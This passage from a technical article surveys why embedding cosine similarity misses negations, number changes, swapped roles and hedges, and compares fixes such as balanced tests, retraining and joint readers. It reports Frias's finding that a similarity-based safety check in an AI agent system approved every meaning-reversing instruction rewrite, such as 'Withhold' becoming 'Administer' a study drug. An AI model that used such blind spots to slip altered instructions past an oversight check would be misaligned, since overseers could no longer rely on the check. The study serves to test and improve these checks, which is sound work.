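Learned embeddings soften this pattern because they give "robbery" and "heist" similar vectors. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, shows how much they soften it with the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". Human raters scored its similarity to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 4.8 out of 5. Cao used nine general-purpose models to compare that paraphrase with a simple negation of the first headline. The table shows results for four of the models, plus the word-count cosines, which assume that the negation only adds "not".

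| Method | Paraphrase | Negated headline |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| bge-large-en-v1.5 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Eight of the nine models scored the negated headline higher, and multilingual-e5 tied them. The gap is much smaller than with word counts, partly because some models give almost everything a high score. The E5 models score even pairs that humans consider unrelated between 0.6 and 1.

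Cao's larger test is stronger evidence than one headline, and its results are better. It used sentence pairs from a standard similarity benchmark that humans had scored as close to equivalent. Eight general-purpose models scored the paraphrase above the negated sentence in 77% of cases on average, with individual models between 73% and 84%. The models therefore usually rank ordinary paraphrases above simple negations, but they get the order wrong nearly a quarter of the time, which is too often for a fact-checker.

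### Where the problem comes from

Pooling reduces the effect of changing a single word. If a model averages $n$ token vectors and an edit changes one of them from $x$ to $y$, the average moves by only $(y-x)/n$, so the edit matters less in a longer sentence. The layers before pooling can counteract this by letting "not" change the vectors of all the words around it, but only if training has rewarded this. Averages of fixed word vectors have no such layers. Chiang, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS*, found that with such averages, negating a sentence changed the embedding much less than replacing one word with a synonym.

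The same effect occurs with a long sentence in a modern model. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (Kersting, Castelli and colleagues, 2026) used the SONAR model to embed a 44-word sentence from US federal regulations saying that additional funding "may be available". Changing the phrase to "may not be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the original, while changing it to "may very well be available" gave 0.96.

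This example is weaker than it looks because funding that may be available may also not be available. The negated sentence therefore changes the emphasis but doesn't contradict the original. "May very well" also expresses more confidence than "may", so the example compares two small changes in certainty. Cao's polar bear headline also uses "may", so its negation probably has the same weakness. Sentences with "will" and "will not" would make a cleaner test.

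Some models do react to "not", at least in short texts. Keuren, Ponsen and Bagheri (2026), in *Finding Meaning in Embeddings*, inserted either a negation or an article, such as "the", at random points in Dutch and English texts. With GroNLP, a Dutch model, and short descriptions of job skills such as "giving orders", the negation moved the embedding further than the article did, and the two sets of scores overlapped by only about 2%. With FastText, an older model, the negation moved the embedding less than the article did. However, random insertion often produces ungrammatical text, and very short phrases contain few other words to dilute the effect of a negation.

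Training also rewards a model for placing texts on the same topic close together. Naser Moghadasi (2026), in *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind*, gives the example of "this film is superb" and "this film is dreadful". They have the same subject and structure and differ in one word, so a model trained this way will put them close together.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from HEROS, the test set that Chiang and colleagues built. They took 1,000 Reddit comments and changed each one in six ways: with a synonym, an antonym, a typo, a random word and two kinds of negation. They then compared about 60 models, including groups of models trained on different data:

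- Models trained only on questions and answers barely reacted to negation. This makes sense, because "yes, it is" and "no, it isn't" both answer the same question.
- Models trained on paraphrase collections, which included entailment data with contradictory pairs, reacted strongly to negations and antonyms. The one exception was a very small model.
- Models trained on 1.17 billion pairs of all kinds were insensitive again. Only 0.24% of their training pairs were entailment data, and most of these models scored a negated sentence as closer to the original than one with a synonym.

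The usual similarity benchmarks don't show how differently models handle negation. Two models with average scores of 81.07 and 81.12 behaved quite differently on the negated comments.

Training pairs also seldom differ only in polarity, number or role, so the loss rarely penalizes a model for missing these differences. Suppose a model gives the matching text a cosine of 0.8 and the only non-matching text, on another topic, a cosine of 0.2. The loss is then 0.44. If developers add the negated sentence as another non-matching text and the model gives it 0.95, the loss rises to 1.00, and training will push the negated sentence away. If the negated sentence isn't in the data, its cosine can stay at 0.95 without raising the loss. The same applies to changing "two" to "three", or to a sentence that swaps the police and the suspects.

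Finally, cosine is symmetric: $\cos(a,b)$ always equals $\cos(b,a)$. Support is not: the harbour sentence supports its shortened version, but not the other way round. If a cut-off passes the pair in one direction, it also passes it in the other. Better training data can't fix this as long as the model embeds both texts in the same way. (Some search models embed questions and documents differently, but they do this to match questions with answers, not to test support.)

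### Scores for other types of edit

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a safety check in an AI agent system that was meant to catch rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. Replacing "Withhold" with "Administer" in "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness" gave a cosine similarity of 0.9608 with the original. Cosine similarity based on word counts would be 10/11, or 0.91, because the two versions share 10 of their 11 words.

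Frias ran the check with the model nomic-embed-text-v1.5 on 56 edits that changed the meaning of an instruction and 15 that kept it, divided between two collections. This table gives the AUROC by type of edit. An AUROC of 0 means that every damaging edit of that type scored above every faithful rewording.

| Edit | First collection | Second collection |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
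| Changed quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Added or removed negation | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleted condition | 0.480 | 0.467 |

Changes of obligation and quantity did much more damage here than negation, which was close to chance despite its reputation as the worst case. The exact values mean little, because each row covers only a handful of edits and the first collection had only five faithful rewordings. The comparison also mixes the effect of meaning with the effect of shared wording, and separating them would need a more careful design.

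#### Certainty

Truong and colleagues used MPNet, a popular embedding model, to compare "Global warming is real" with three other sentences. "Global warming is a hoax" received the highest similarity score, 0.81, even though it contradicts the original. "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78, and a sentence saying there is not enough evidence to claim that it is real scored 0.72.

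They trained the model further, which lowered the score for "hoax" to 0.39 and raised the score for "no doubt" to 0.85. But the training paired hedged sentences with unhedged ones as matches, so that "I will probably go to school" would end up near "I will go to school". This may be reasonable for a search engine, though it would make things worse for the harbour sentence because it teaches the model to treat "may have helped" and "helped" as nearly the same.

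#### Numbers

In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differed only in a number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answer with a 20% stake should be closer to the question than the answer with a 5% stake. Averaged over several ways of writing numbers, the models' accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing.

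The models based on large language models scored 56%, compared with 51% for the older types. Some number formats were much easier than others. NV-Embed-v2 scored 74% on numbers such as 0.8 but 49% on four-digit numbers. The task is harder than noticing a changed number, though, because the model has to place 20% on the correct side of 15%. Deng and colleagues think the likely cause is that training concentrates on the meaning of whole sentences and neglects details, but they didn't test this directly.

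Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, tested 24 models, including several from 2026, on measurements without a surrounding sentence. In both of the models they examined most closely, "2.5 meters" was closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters". The first two phrases differ by only one character, and the models' similarity scores generally followed the characters more than the quantities. The models correctly identified which of two measurements was nearer to a third 68% of the time on average, and the best model did so 75% of the time. Larger models weren't reliably better, and Qwen3-Embedding-8B did slightly worse than the version with 0.6 billion parameters.

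#### Names and roles

HEROS replaces only verbs and adjectives, so it can't show how embedding similarity responds when a summary swaps one person's name for another. That is a serious gap, because such swaps were common among the meaning-changing edits that Kovatchev and colleagues found.

The evidence about roles is better. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, started with 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". "The author was saved by the lawyer" has the same meaning but a different structure, while "The author saved the lawyer" has the same structure but reverses the roles. Human similarity ratings reflected who did what to whom, but the internal vectors of four language models, from BERT to Llama 2, mostly reflected sentence structure. None of the four was trained to compare sentences, so the result may not apply exactly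 to embedding models.

### Does BERTScore avoid the problem?

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, skips pooling and compares token vectors directly. For each token in the claim, it finds the most similar token in the source, and then averages these best matches. This average is the precision:

$$P = \frac{1}{|c|}\sum_{i \in c}\max_{j \in s}\cos(c_i, s_j)$$

Here $c$ is the claim, $s$ is the source, and $|c|$ is the number of tokens in the claim. Recall, $R$, is the same calculation starting from the source's tokens. The final score is usually $F = 2PR/(P+R)$.

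If a claim only leaves things out, all its tokens still have good matches in the source, so precision stays high and only recall falls. Precision is a better starting point than $F$ for judging whether the source supports a summary, because harmless omissions lower $F$.

But BERTScore still averages over tokens, so one wrong word has little effect. Suppose, in the twelve-word example, that "three" matches "two" with a cosine of 0.8 and every other word matches perfectly. Precision is then $(11 + 0.8)/12$, or 0.98. If the best matches for the words of the full rewrite average 0.75, that is its score, and the altered claim still ranks above the faithful rewrite. Swapped roles are also hard to catch, since "police" and "men" can each be matched to the same word in the other sentence, regardless of position. Their vectors do depend on context, so the swap may lower the score slightly.

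These numbers are invented, but Frias cites a 2023 study by Anschütz and colleagues, which found that evaluation metrics learned from language models of this kind were insensitive to negation. It seems safest to assume that BERTScore has the same weakness until a test on the relevant edits shows otherwise.

### Is the information there, but hidden from cosine?

Some researchers think the problem lies in cosine similarity rather than in the embeddings it compares. Naser Moghadasi makes the most direct case, testing eleven embedding models from 2021 to 2026 on sentences from film reviews. A linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, told positive from negative sentences with up to 91.3% accuracy. Yet the average cosine similarity between two sentences of the same sentiment was only 0.003 to 0.064 higher than between two of opposite sentiment.

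The explanation is again dilution, this time across the dimensions of the vector. In Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the model with the most accurate probe, the direction that separates positive from negative sentences accounts for 4.3% of the variation between embeddings. Suppose that this direction holds a share $\rho$ of a vector's squared length, and an edit reverses that part and leaves the rest alone. The cosine between the old and new vectors is then

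$$(1-\rho) - \rho = 1 - 2\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0.043$, completely reversing the sentiment gives a cosine similarity of 0.91. A probe that measures only the sentiment direction can easily detect the reversal, but cosine similarity weights all directions equally.

*Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) supports a similar conclusion, that a small angle between two vectors doesn't guarantee they hold the same usable information. The study made several vectors for the same sentence, including the average of its tokens and the vector of the marker token. In the model Electra, these two were almost at right angles, yet they did about equally well on a range of language tasks. They performed very differently in RoBERTa, even though they were very close together. This evidence is indirect because the models weren't trained for sentence similarity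 and the study compared different vectors for the same sentence.

If the information is present, giving more weight to the right dimensions should bring it out. Cao tried this without changing the models themselves. For each of many triples of a sentence, its paraphrase and its negation, Cao calculated how much dimension $k$ added to the paraphrase's cosine and subtracted what it added to the negation's. The average difference, rescaled, is $\bar v_k$, and the dimension's weight is

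$$w_k = \frac{e^{a\bar v_k}}{\sum_i e^{a\bar v_i}},$$

where a larger $a$ puts more weight on the dimensions that respond to negation. This raised the average accuracy on simple negations from 77% to 82%, and lowered the correlation with human similarity scores by only about one point. On a harder test that combines negations with antonyms, 200 training examples raised it from 59% to 74%. Using 1,000 examples added little more.

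Cosine similarity hides some of the information that embeddings hold about negation. Recovering information about numbers looks less promising. Opitz and Michail trained a linear probe on the differences between pairs of embeddings, and the average rank correlation with the true distances rose only from 0.33 to 0.36. No model got above 0.52, and several did worse than with plain cosine. Denning and colleagues likewise found little sign of roles, meaning who did what, in any subset of the components of their models' internal vectors. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that relate words to each other, did track roles reliably. This suggests a model can work out who did what and still lose most of that information before it produces a sentence vector.

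The sentiment result is also limited as evidence about claims. A review's sentiment can be judged from one sentence, or even a word such as "dreadful", but judging whether a source supports a claim requires comparing two texts. Naser Moghadasi also found small cosine gaps for topic, between 0.02 and 0.08, although embeddings are useful for finding texts on a topic. As he acknowledges, embeddings can still rank texts well when the gap is small.

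These results suggest to me that a probe is worth trying when there are labelled examples of the exact edit that matters, but the embedding may not contain the information needed to detect it.

### High cosine as evidence, and as a search tool

Researchers still offer high cosine similarity as evidence that a rewording kept its meaning. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested whether language models that grade answers change their grades when someone rewords the instructions. To show that the reworded instructions meant the same, they reported an average embedding similarity of 0.93, above what they call a commonly used threshold of 0.80. The negated headline in Cao's polar bear example would also pass that threshold, since it scored 0.93 or more on all nine models.

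The reworded instructions shared relatively few words, so copied wording can't fully explain the high cosine scores. Subasic and colleagues also asked people whether each pair of instructions described the same task, and the average rating was 76 out of 100. These ratings are much better evidence of shared meaning than the cosine score of 0.93, and they suggest that some pairs weren't quite equivalent. Some of the changes in grades may therefore be reasonable responses to slightly different instructions.

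Cosine similarity is much better suited to finding passages. In Cao's tests, the models' scores correlated with human similarity ratings at 0.84 to 0.89, which is good enough to pull a few likely passages out of a large archive. Insensitivity to small edits even helps here. If a claim says that police did *not* arrest two men, an annotator most needs the passage reporting that they did, and a model that gives the two similar embeddings will find it.

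Embedding similarity is also useful for finding possible duplicates, as long as a high score isn't treated as proof. Frias tested a filter from LangChain, a software toolkit, that removes documents as redundant when their cosine similarity reaches 0.95. Depending on the embedding model, the filter dropped 20% to 90% of the documents that disagreed with the one it kept. An editor using such a filter on reports about the harbour robbery could be left with only the uncorrected version.

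## Testing similarity scores with shared wording held constant

A writer can reverse the meaning of the harbour sentence by changing "may have helped" to "cannot have helped", but would probably write a new sentence to restate it for a rival newspaper. Pairs taken from ordinary writing therefore tend to share many words when the meaning changes and few when it stays the same. A similarity score that does badly on such pairs may be insensitive to meaning, or it may respond to meaning but more strongly to wording.

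In *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain*, Blagec, Xu and colleagues (2019) tested six models on sentences from medical papers. They compared 11 pairs that experts had rated as highly similar with 13 pairs in which one sentence negated the other. All six models gave the negated pairs a higher average cosine similarity. With sent2vec, the average was 0.97 for the negated pairs and 0.71 for the similar pairs. But they had made the negated pairs by hand from sentences in the same collection, which probably left most of the words unchanged, so the two groups may have differed as much in shared wording as in meaning.

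### A test with four cells

Separating the two influences takes reversals and restatements with the same amount of overlap. A simple measure of overlap is the Jaccard index. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of different words in the two texts, it is

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of words that occur in both texts divided by the number that occur in either. The table fills the four cells with rewordings of the harbour sentence. The scores are made up.

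| Meaning | Overlap | Rewording | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 0.90 | Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour heist may have helped to plan it. | 0.97 |
| Opposite | 0.90 | Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery cannot have helped to plan it. | 0.92 |
| Same | 0.15 | Officers announced on Tuesday that the port heist was possibly prepared with assistance from a pair of the five males they had detained in its wake. | 0.78 |
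| Opposite | 0.15 | Officers announced on Tuesday that the port heist was certainly prepared without assistance from a pair of the five males they had detained in its wake. | 0.70 |

The two high-overlap versions each replace one of the source's 20 different words, so $J = 19/21$. The two low-overlap versions each share six words with the source, out of 39 different words in the two texts combined, so $J = 6/39$.

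An ordinary test set consists mostly of pairs like the reversal "cannot have helped" and the full rewrite. The reversal scores 0.92 and the rewrite 0.78, so the AUROC on these pairs is 0. But at each level of word overlap with the source, the version that keeps the meaning scores higher, so the AUROC is 1 if the tester compares only versions with equal overlap.

A comparison that doesn't hold shared wording constant is still useful as a stress test. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) uses triplets of a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares the sentence's words, and counts how often a model distinguishes the paraphrase from the distractor. This reasonably resembles what a checker meets in practice. But it can't show whether a failure comes from missing information about meaning or from wording that outweighs that information, which matters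 to anyone trying to repair the checker.

### PAWS fills the two high-overlap cells

*PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) is the best-known test of this kind, built from Wikipedia sentences and Quora questions. An existing collection of 400,000 Quora question pairs contained only about 1,000 pairs with the same words, and 80% of those were paraphrases. A model trained on that collection could do well by treating every such pair as paraphrases.

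To make pairs that share the same words but differ in meaning, Zhang and colleagues swapped words within a sentence. Their program labels each word by its part of speech, or as the name of a person, place or organisation. It then refills each position with a word of the same kind from the same sentence, and a language model picks the most natural result. For example, "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?" Only about 3% of candidates passed the program's filters. Most of the swaps changed the meaning, and human raters judged that 88% of the swapped pairs from Wikipedia were not paraphrases.

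That left too few paraphrases with equally high overlap. Zhang and colleagues produced more by translating Wikipedia sentences into German and back, and kept results whose word counts had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with the original's. Raters accepted 95% of these as paraphrases. Five people judged every pair, and the final collection of 108,463 pairs includes only those on which at least four agreed. This makes the labels reliable but removes borderline cases.

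Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, on the ordinary Quora pairs. It was right on 90.5% of ordinary pairs but only 33.5% of the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. Only about 31% of those PAWS pairs are paraphrases, so a model that called every pair a paraphrase would be right about 31% of the time. BERT was evidently close to doing that, and its balanced accuracy was probably near 50%, about the same as guessing.

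Adding about 12,000 PAWS pairs to the training data raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS to 85.0% and left its accuracy on ordinary pairs unchanged. A model that used only counts of words and two-word sequences rose from 29.0% to 30.0%. BERT had an advantage over the embedding models in the previous section because it read both sentences together and could compare their words directly.

PAWS fills both high-overlap cells, since 44% of its main Wikipedia pairs are paraphrases, although Frias says that a set like it supplies only one of the four cells. It leaves both low-overlap cells empty, so a checker could do well on PAWS and still reject the full rewrite of the harbour sentence. *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task* (2021) looked for paraphrases that share as few words as possible, which helps to fill one of these gaps. The other gap is contradictions that use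 different words, the usual form of disagreement between two newspapers.

### Frias's balanced test

Frias filled all four cells with a small set of 80 pairs. The pairs cover two tasks, deciding whether two hypotheses are the same and deciding whether a rewritten instruction keeps its constraint. For each task, Frias took ten starting texts and used a language model to produce variants for every cell. Frias matched the overlap of same-meaning and opposite-meaning variants before running any embedding model on them. Nine configurations of seven embedding models then scored the pairs, giving 18 combinations of configuration and task.

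In Frias's material, a natural reversal had an overlap of about 0.72 with the original and a full restatement about 0.06. When Frias compared only these two types, the AUROC was exactly 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations and never above 0.040. This is unlikely to be luck, even with so few pairs. If reversals and restatements were equally likely to score higher, the same type would score higher for all ten starting texts with a probability of only $2/2^{10}$, or about 0.002.

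With shared wording held constant, AUROC ranged from 0.440 to 0.815 across configurations, and about half reached at least 0.73. The configuration used in the safety check that Frias set out to test stayed at chance, scoring 0.535 on one task and 0.440 on the other.

All nine model configurations separated pairs with high wording overlap from pairs with low overlap almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.975. But Frias had deliberately chosen two groups that differed widely in overlap, and the AUROC dropped to between 0.62 and 0.93 when the difference was smaller.

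Frias was at first misled by comparing reversals that kept the original's wording with restatements that didn't. The reversals moved the embedding less than the restatements in all 180 of these comparisons, and Frias briefly treated this as a headline finding. With word overlap held constant, reversals moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons.

The difference in wording also helps explain why results were so much better on Cao's tests than on Frias's uneven one. In Cao's data, embedding models ranked a paraphrase above a negated sentence 77% of the time. Paraphrases in the usual benchmarks keep many of the original words. Chiang and colleagues measured shared wording on a scale where identical texts score 100, and pairs in one standard benchmark averaged 56. Frias's full restatements shared almost no wording with their originals, which lowered their similarity scores much more.

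The two strongest models in Frias's test, bge and mxbai, distinguished reversals from paraphrases with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.90 when both shared about 72% of their words with the original. This is the most relevant comparison for one-word edits. But each figure is based on ten reversal pairs and ten paraphrase pairs, and the 95% confidence interval for the highest runs from 0.73 to 1.00.

Frias acknowledges the study's other limits. It has one author and one annotator, and one language model produced the texts, which are mostly short instructions about software or medicine. Most confidence intervals for individual cells include chance level. The results are good evidence that an uneven test can turn a mediocre score into a terrible one, but much weaker evidence about which embedding model to choose.

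Similarity scores did worse in a larger test. Jiaqi Deng's *Computation Over Geometry* (2026) drew 900 English pairs from a later version of PAWS and matched paraphrases and non-paraphrases even more closely on word overlap. Most embedding models had an AUROC between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best reached 0.70. Models from the bge family were among those that did badly. The most likely explanation for the difference from Frias's results is that Frias's reversals usually change a word, while PAWS mostly moves words around, and a single vector seems to represent word order poorly. A model that detects "cannot" may still miss the change in meaning when the harbour sentence is reordered so that the suspects accuse the police.

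### Why no single cut-off works

A checker needs a cut-off to turn a score into a verdict. The four made-up scores show why choosing one is difficult, even when the model always scores a rewording that keeps the meaning above one that changes it if both share the same amount of wording with the source.

| Cut-off | Versions it accepts | Kept meanings accepted | Changed meanings rejected | Balanced accuracy |
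|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | "Heist" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 75% |
| 0.85 | "Heist", "cannot have helped" | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| 0.75 | All but the low-overlap reversal | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 75% |

Two cut-offs, 0.95 for high overlap and 0.75 for low, would classify all four correctly. In Frias's data, the best cut-offs for high-overlap and low-overlap pairs differed by 0.11 to 0.56, with a median of 0.26. Using one cut-off for both lowered balanced accuracy by 5 to 15 percentage points.

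The cut-offs used in practice did worse. Frias collected five, ranging from 0.30 to 0.95, from software packages and vendors' advice, and tried each with all nine configurations on both jobs. Across these 90 combinations, balanced accuracy had a median of 52.5% and never exceeded 70%. The safety check used a cut-off of 0.60. All 56 edits that changed the meaning scored at least 0.83, so it approved them, along with the 15 faithful rewordings. Even a cut-off tuned on the test data would have given a balanced accuracy of at most 58%.

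A similarity cut-off chosen for one embedding model also can't be reused for another. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) examines caches that store a chatbot's answers and reuse one when a new question seems close enough to an old one. With the embedding model MiniLM, a question and its nearest neighbour typically had a cosine similarity of 0.55. With gte-base, randomly chosen pairs of questions averaged about 0.74, so a cut-off of 0.55 would accept almost any pair. The equivalent cut-off for gte-base was 0.85.

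Raising the similarity cut-off reduces mistakes but also rejects most of the useful matches. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) measured this on short search queries. At a cut-off of 0.80, the cache reused an answer for 85.6% of queries, with an error rate of 34.3%. At 0.99, the error rate fell to 1.4%, but the cache reused an answer for only 10.9% of queries. On longer chatbot prompts, the error rate at 0.80 was lower, at 11.4%, probably because short queries are easier to confuse with one another.

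Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026), in *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, argue that some errors are unavoidable with any fixed cut-off. Their argument borrows from earlier work on models that match images with captions. Suppose that a text made up of two parts, $x_1$ and $x_2$, has to stay close to each of them so that a search on either part will find it. Its embedding $e$ will then be roughly the sum of the parts' embeddings, scaled to length 1:

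$$e(x_1x_2) \approx \frac{e(x_1)+e(x_2)}{\lVert e(x_1)+e(x_2)\rVert}.$$

A sum of word vectors doesn't depend on word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have nearly the same vector. A similarity cut-off loose enough to accept ordinary paraphrases will also accept the swapped sentence.

The argument shows that such pairs exist, not that they are common, and it holds only if the sum is a good approximation. Real models adjust each word's vector to its context, so they can partly avoid this problem. Still, Deng's results on rearranged words roughly match what the argument predicts.

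### Changing the model or adding overlap

The easiest fix is to switch to a better embedding model. Frias tried mxbai, one of the two strongest models in the balanced test, on two sets of rewritten instructions from the safety check. It scored 0.485 and 0.433, both below the chance level of 0.5. The instructions had the usual uneven overlap in wording, so the model's ability to compare pairs with equal overlap helped little.

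The checker could use the overlap, $J$, as well as the cosine. In the made-up scores, subtracting $0.25J$ from each cosine leaves about 0.75 and 0.74 for the versions that keep the meaning, and 0.70 and 0.66 for the reversals, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates the two groups.

Frias fitted a formula of this kind to the balanced pairs and predicted in advance that it would pass. On the first set of instructions it scored 0.750. On the second, which came from a separate writing session, it scored 0.533. The faithful rewordings in the first set had overlaps between 0.11 and 0.50, while those in the second ranged from 0.06 to 0.79. The relation between wording and meaning had changed with the writer, so the correction no longer fitted. (An off-the-shelf entailment model also fell to 0.533 on the second set, though with only ten faithful rewordings that figure is very uncertain.)

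A newspaper could easily make the same mistake by tuning a checker on examples from one desk and then using it on another's copy.

### Retraining on near misses

A more thorough fix is to train the embedding model on pairs that differ by a small but important edit, so that it learns to score them as less similar. This improves results on similar edits but can make the model worse at search. *NevIR* (2023) tested models on pairs of documents that differ in a negation, with one query matching each document. A model has to rank the two documents correctly for both queries, which would happen 25% of the time by guessing. Training on such examples greatly improved the results, but the models got worse at ranking ordinary search results.

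An overall average can hide a large drop on one type of task. When Truong and colleagues retrained MPNet on negated and hedged sentences, its average on 56 general tests fell only from 58.8 to 57.1, but its retrieval score fell from 43.1 to 35.8. The retraining raised its success rate on the NevIR test from 8% to 41%, still far below the human score of 100%.

Truong and colleagues also trained versions on negations alone and on hedges alone, and tested them on a smaller set of tasks. Retrieval fell from 48.5 to 30.9 with negations alone and to 34.6 with both, but was 48.8 with hedges alone. Adding the hedged examples made the drop smaller, but those examples also make the model less sensitive to a lost hedge, which is a poor tradeoff for crime reports.

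Ralev and colleagues measured how much search quality four embedding models lose when also trained on near misses. They trained one version of each model on 100,000 examples from a question-answering collection, and another on the same examples plus about 24,000 near misses with changed negation, word order or spatial relations. They then tested both versions on searches unlike the training data, using a score that is higher when relevant passages rank near the top of the first ten results.

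| Model | Without near misses | With near misses | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM-L6 | 0.439 | 0.401 | −8.7% |
| MiniLM-L12 | 0.467 | 0.424 | −9.2% |
| GTE-Small | 0.481 | 0.442 | −8.1% |
| GTE-ModernBERT-base | 0.543 | 0.324 | −40.3% |

The benefit also varied with the type of change. Near misses with a changed negation or spatial relation moved clearly away from the original, but those with changed word order moved less.

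Some of this drawback may come from the training method. In each added example, the "matching" text was the original sentence, not a paraphrase. The model could therefore reduce its loss by treating any change of wording as important, which a search model shouldn't do. Paraphrases that share as many words with the original as the near misses do, as in PAWS, would be better matching texts. Training runs were also very short, typically about four minutes.

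Deng trained three small embedding models on PAWS, and they reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.93 on new PAWS pairs. But their AUROC on Quora pairs with matched word overlap fell from 0.81–0.83 to 0.69–0.74, and their correlation with human similarity ratings fell from almost 0.9 to about 0.6. The models had learned to recognise PAWS edits but had become worse at judging similarity in general.

Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Reproducing NevIR* that developers can limit the loss by checking both negation and ordinary ranking during training and keeping the version that best balances them. They also found that training on negated documents didn't reliably help with queries that exclude something, such as a request for Dutch flowers other than tulips, and that training on those queries didn't reliably help with negated documents. Only one type of model, which reads the query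 and the document together, generalised between the two tasks.

### Comparing the texts before compressing them

Deng's results suggest why reading the texts together helps. Deng gave language models two sentences at once and trained a simple classifier on the models' internal state after they had read both. The classifier's AUROC was 0.90 to 0.96 for the main models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. When the same models read each sentence separately, a classifier given both vectors did little better than chance. Replacing the second sentence with an unrelated one also reduced performance to chance, so the original classifier was using the relation between the two sentences.

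Separate readings keep some of the information needed to recover this relation, but extracting it takes much more labelled data. A more powerful classifier needed about 49,000 labelled pairs to reach an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.87 from separate readings, while the classifier for joint reading needed about 1,200 pairs.

Comparing individual words isn't enough either. Ralev and colleagues tested MaxSim, the same calculation as BERTScore's precision. It ranked search results well but gave near misses almost the same scores as identical sentences, so the earlier suspicion about BERTScore looks justified. A small network that used the whole pattern of matches between tokens was much better at rejecting near misses.

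The practical solution is to keep the embedding model unchanged and add a second step. Deng simulated this with a collection of 2,222 sentences, some of which had a near-identical twin with a different meaning. Cosine produced a shortlist of ten for each query, and a joint reader then chose among them. When the correct match had such a twin, cosine alone ranked the correct match first 47% of the time, and adding the joint reader raised this to 83%.

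The second step was less effective at detecting when there was no correct answer. When the collection held only the misleading twin, cosine alone returned an answer 99% of the time, and the joint reader did so 45% of the time. A fact-checking tool built this way would too often offer a contradicting passage as a match.

Joint readers also need the right training. Learning to judge whether a passage is relevant to a query may not teach a model to compare meaning, because a passage that denies a claim is still highly relevant to it. On Deng's 900 pairs, the joint reader BGE-reranker-large had an AUROC of 0.94, but others trained to judge relevance scored between 0.55 and 0.64, no better than embeddings.

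The joint reader adds only modest computing time if cosine similarity is used to search first. In Deng's collection, it had to process ten pairs per query instead of 2,222, and the stored embeddings didn't have to change. An editor who already has the claim and its source has only one pair to check, and so has little reason to use cosine to save time.

Reading both sentences together doesn't by itself make a classifier sensitive to their order. In Deng's tests, swapping them barely changed the score, as expected from a classifier trained to recognise paraphrases. Like cosine similarity, such a classifier can't distinguish a fair omission from an unsupported addition.

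## Checkers that ask whether the source supports the claim

Unlike cosine similarity, which treats both texts the same way, the checkers in this section test whether the source supports the claim. They can therefore in principle accept the shortened harbour sentence and reject a version that adds a detail.

One small change is enough to show what each kind of checker can miss. The source is again the harbour sentence:

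> Police said on Tuesday that two of the five men arrested after the harbour robbery may have helped to plan it.

The claim changes "may have helped" to "helped", so the source doesn't support it, even though the claim keeps every number, date and participant. All scores for harbour sentences below are made up to show the arithmetic.

### Entailment models

An entailment model reads a premise and a hypothesis and divides its probability among three labels: entailment, contradiction and neutral. When it checks a summary, the source is the premise and the claim is the hypothesis. If the source says that men "may have helped" to plan a robbery and the claim says that they "helped", the right label is neutral, because the men may also have had nothing to do with it. A checker that flags only contradictions will miss this change.

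Researchers first tried these models on summaries in 2019. According to *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026), models trained on the standard entailment collections transferred poorly to the new job, and hardly any labelled summaries existed to train on instead. FactCC, the checker introduced in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019), gets round the shortage with manufactured errors:

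1. Pick a sentence at random from a news article. The article supports it, since it comes from there.
2. Make damaged copies by swapping a name, number, date or pronoun, or by negating the sentence. New names and numbers come from the same article, so "two of the five men" could become "five of the five men".
3. Make harmless copies by translating the sentence into another language and back.
4. Train BERT to read the article with one of these sentences and answer "consistent" or "inconsistent".

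Some of the manufactured errors are absurd, such as a published example in which "Charlton coach Guy Luzon" becomes "Charlton coach Bordeaux". The errors were also fairly easy for language models to detect by 2022. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) tested whether 14 models scored a correct summary of a BBC article higher than one with a FactCC swap. With one of the scoring methods, every model was right at least 85% of the time on every type of swap. Number swaps were the hardest type for 12 of the 14 models.

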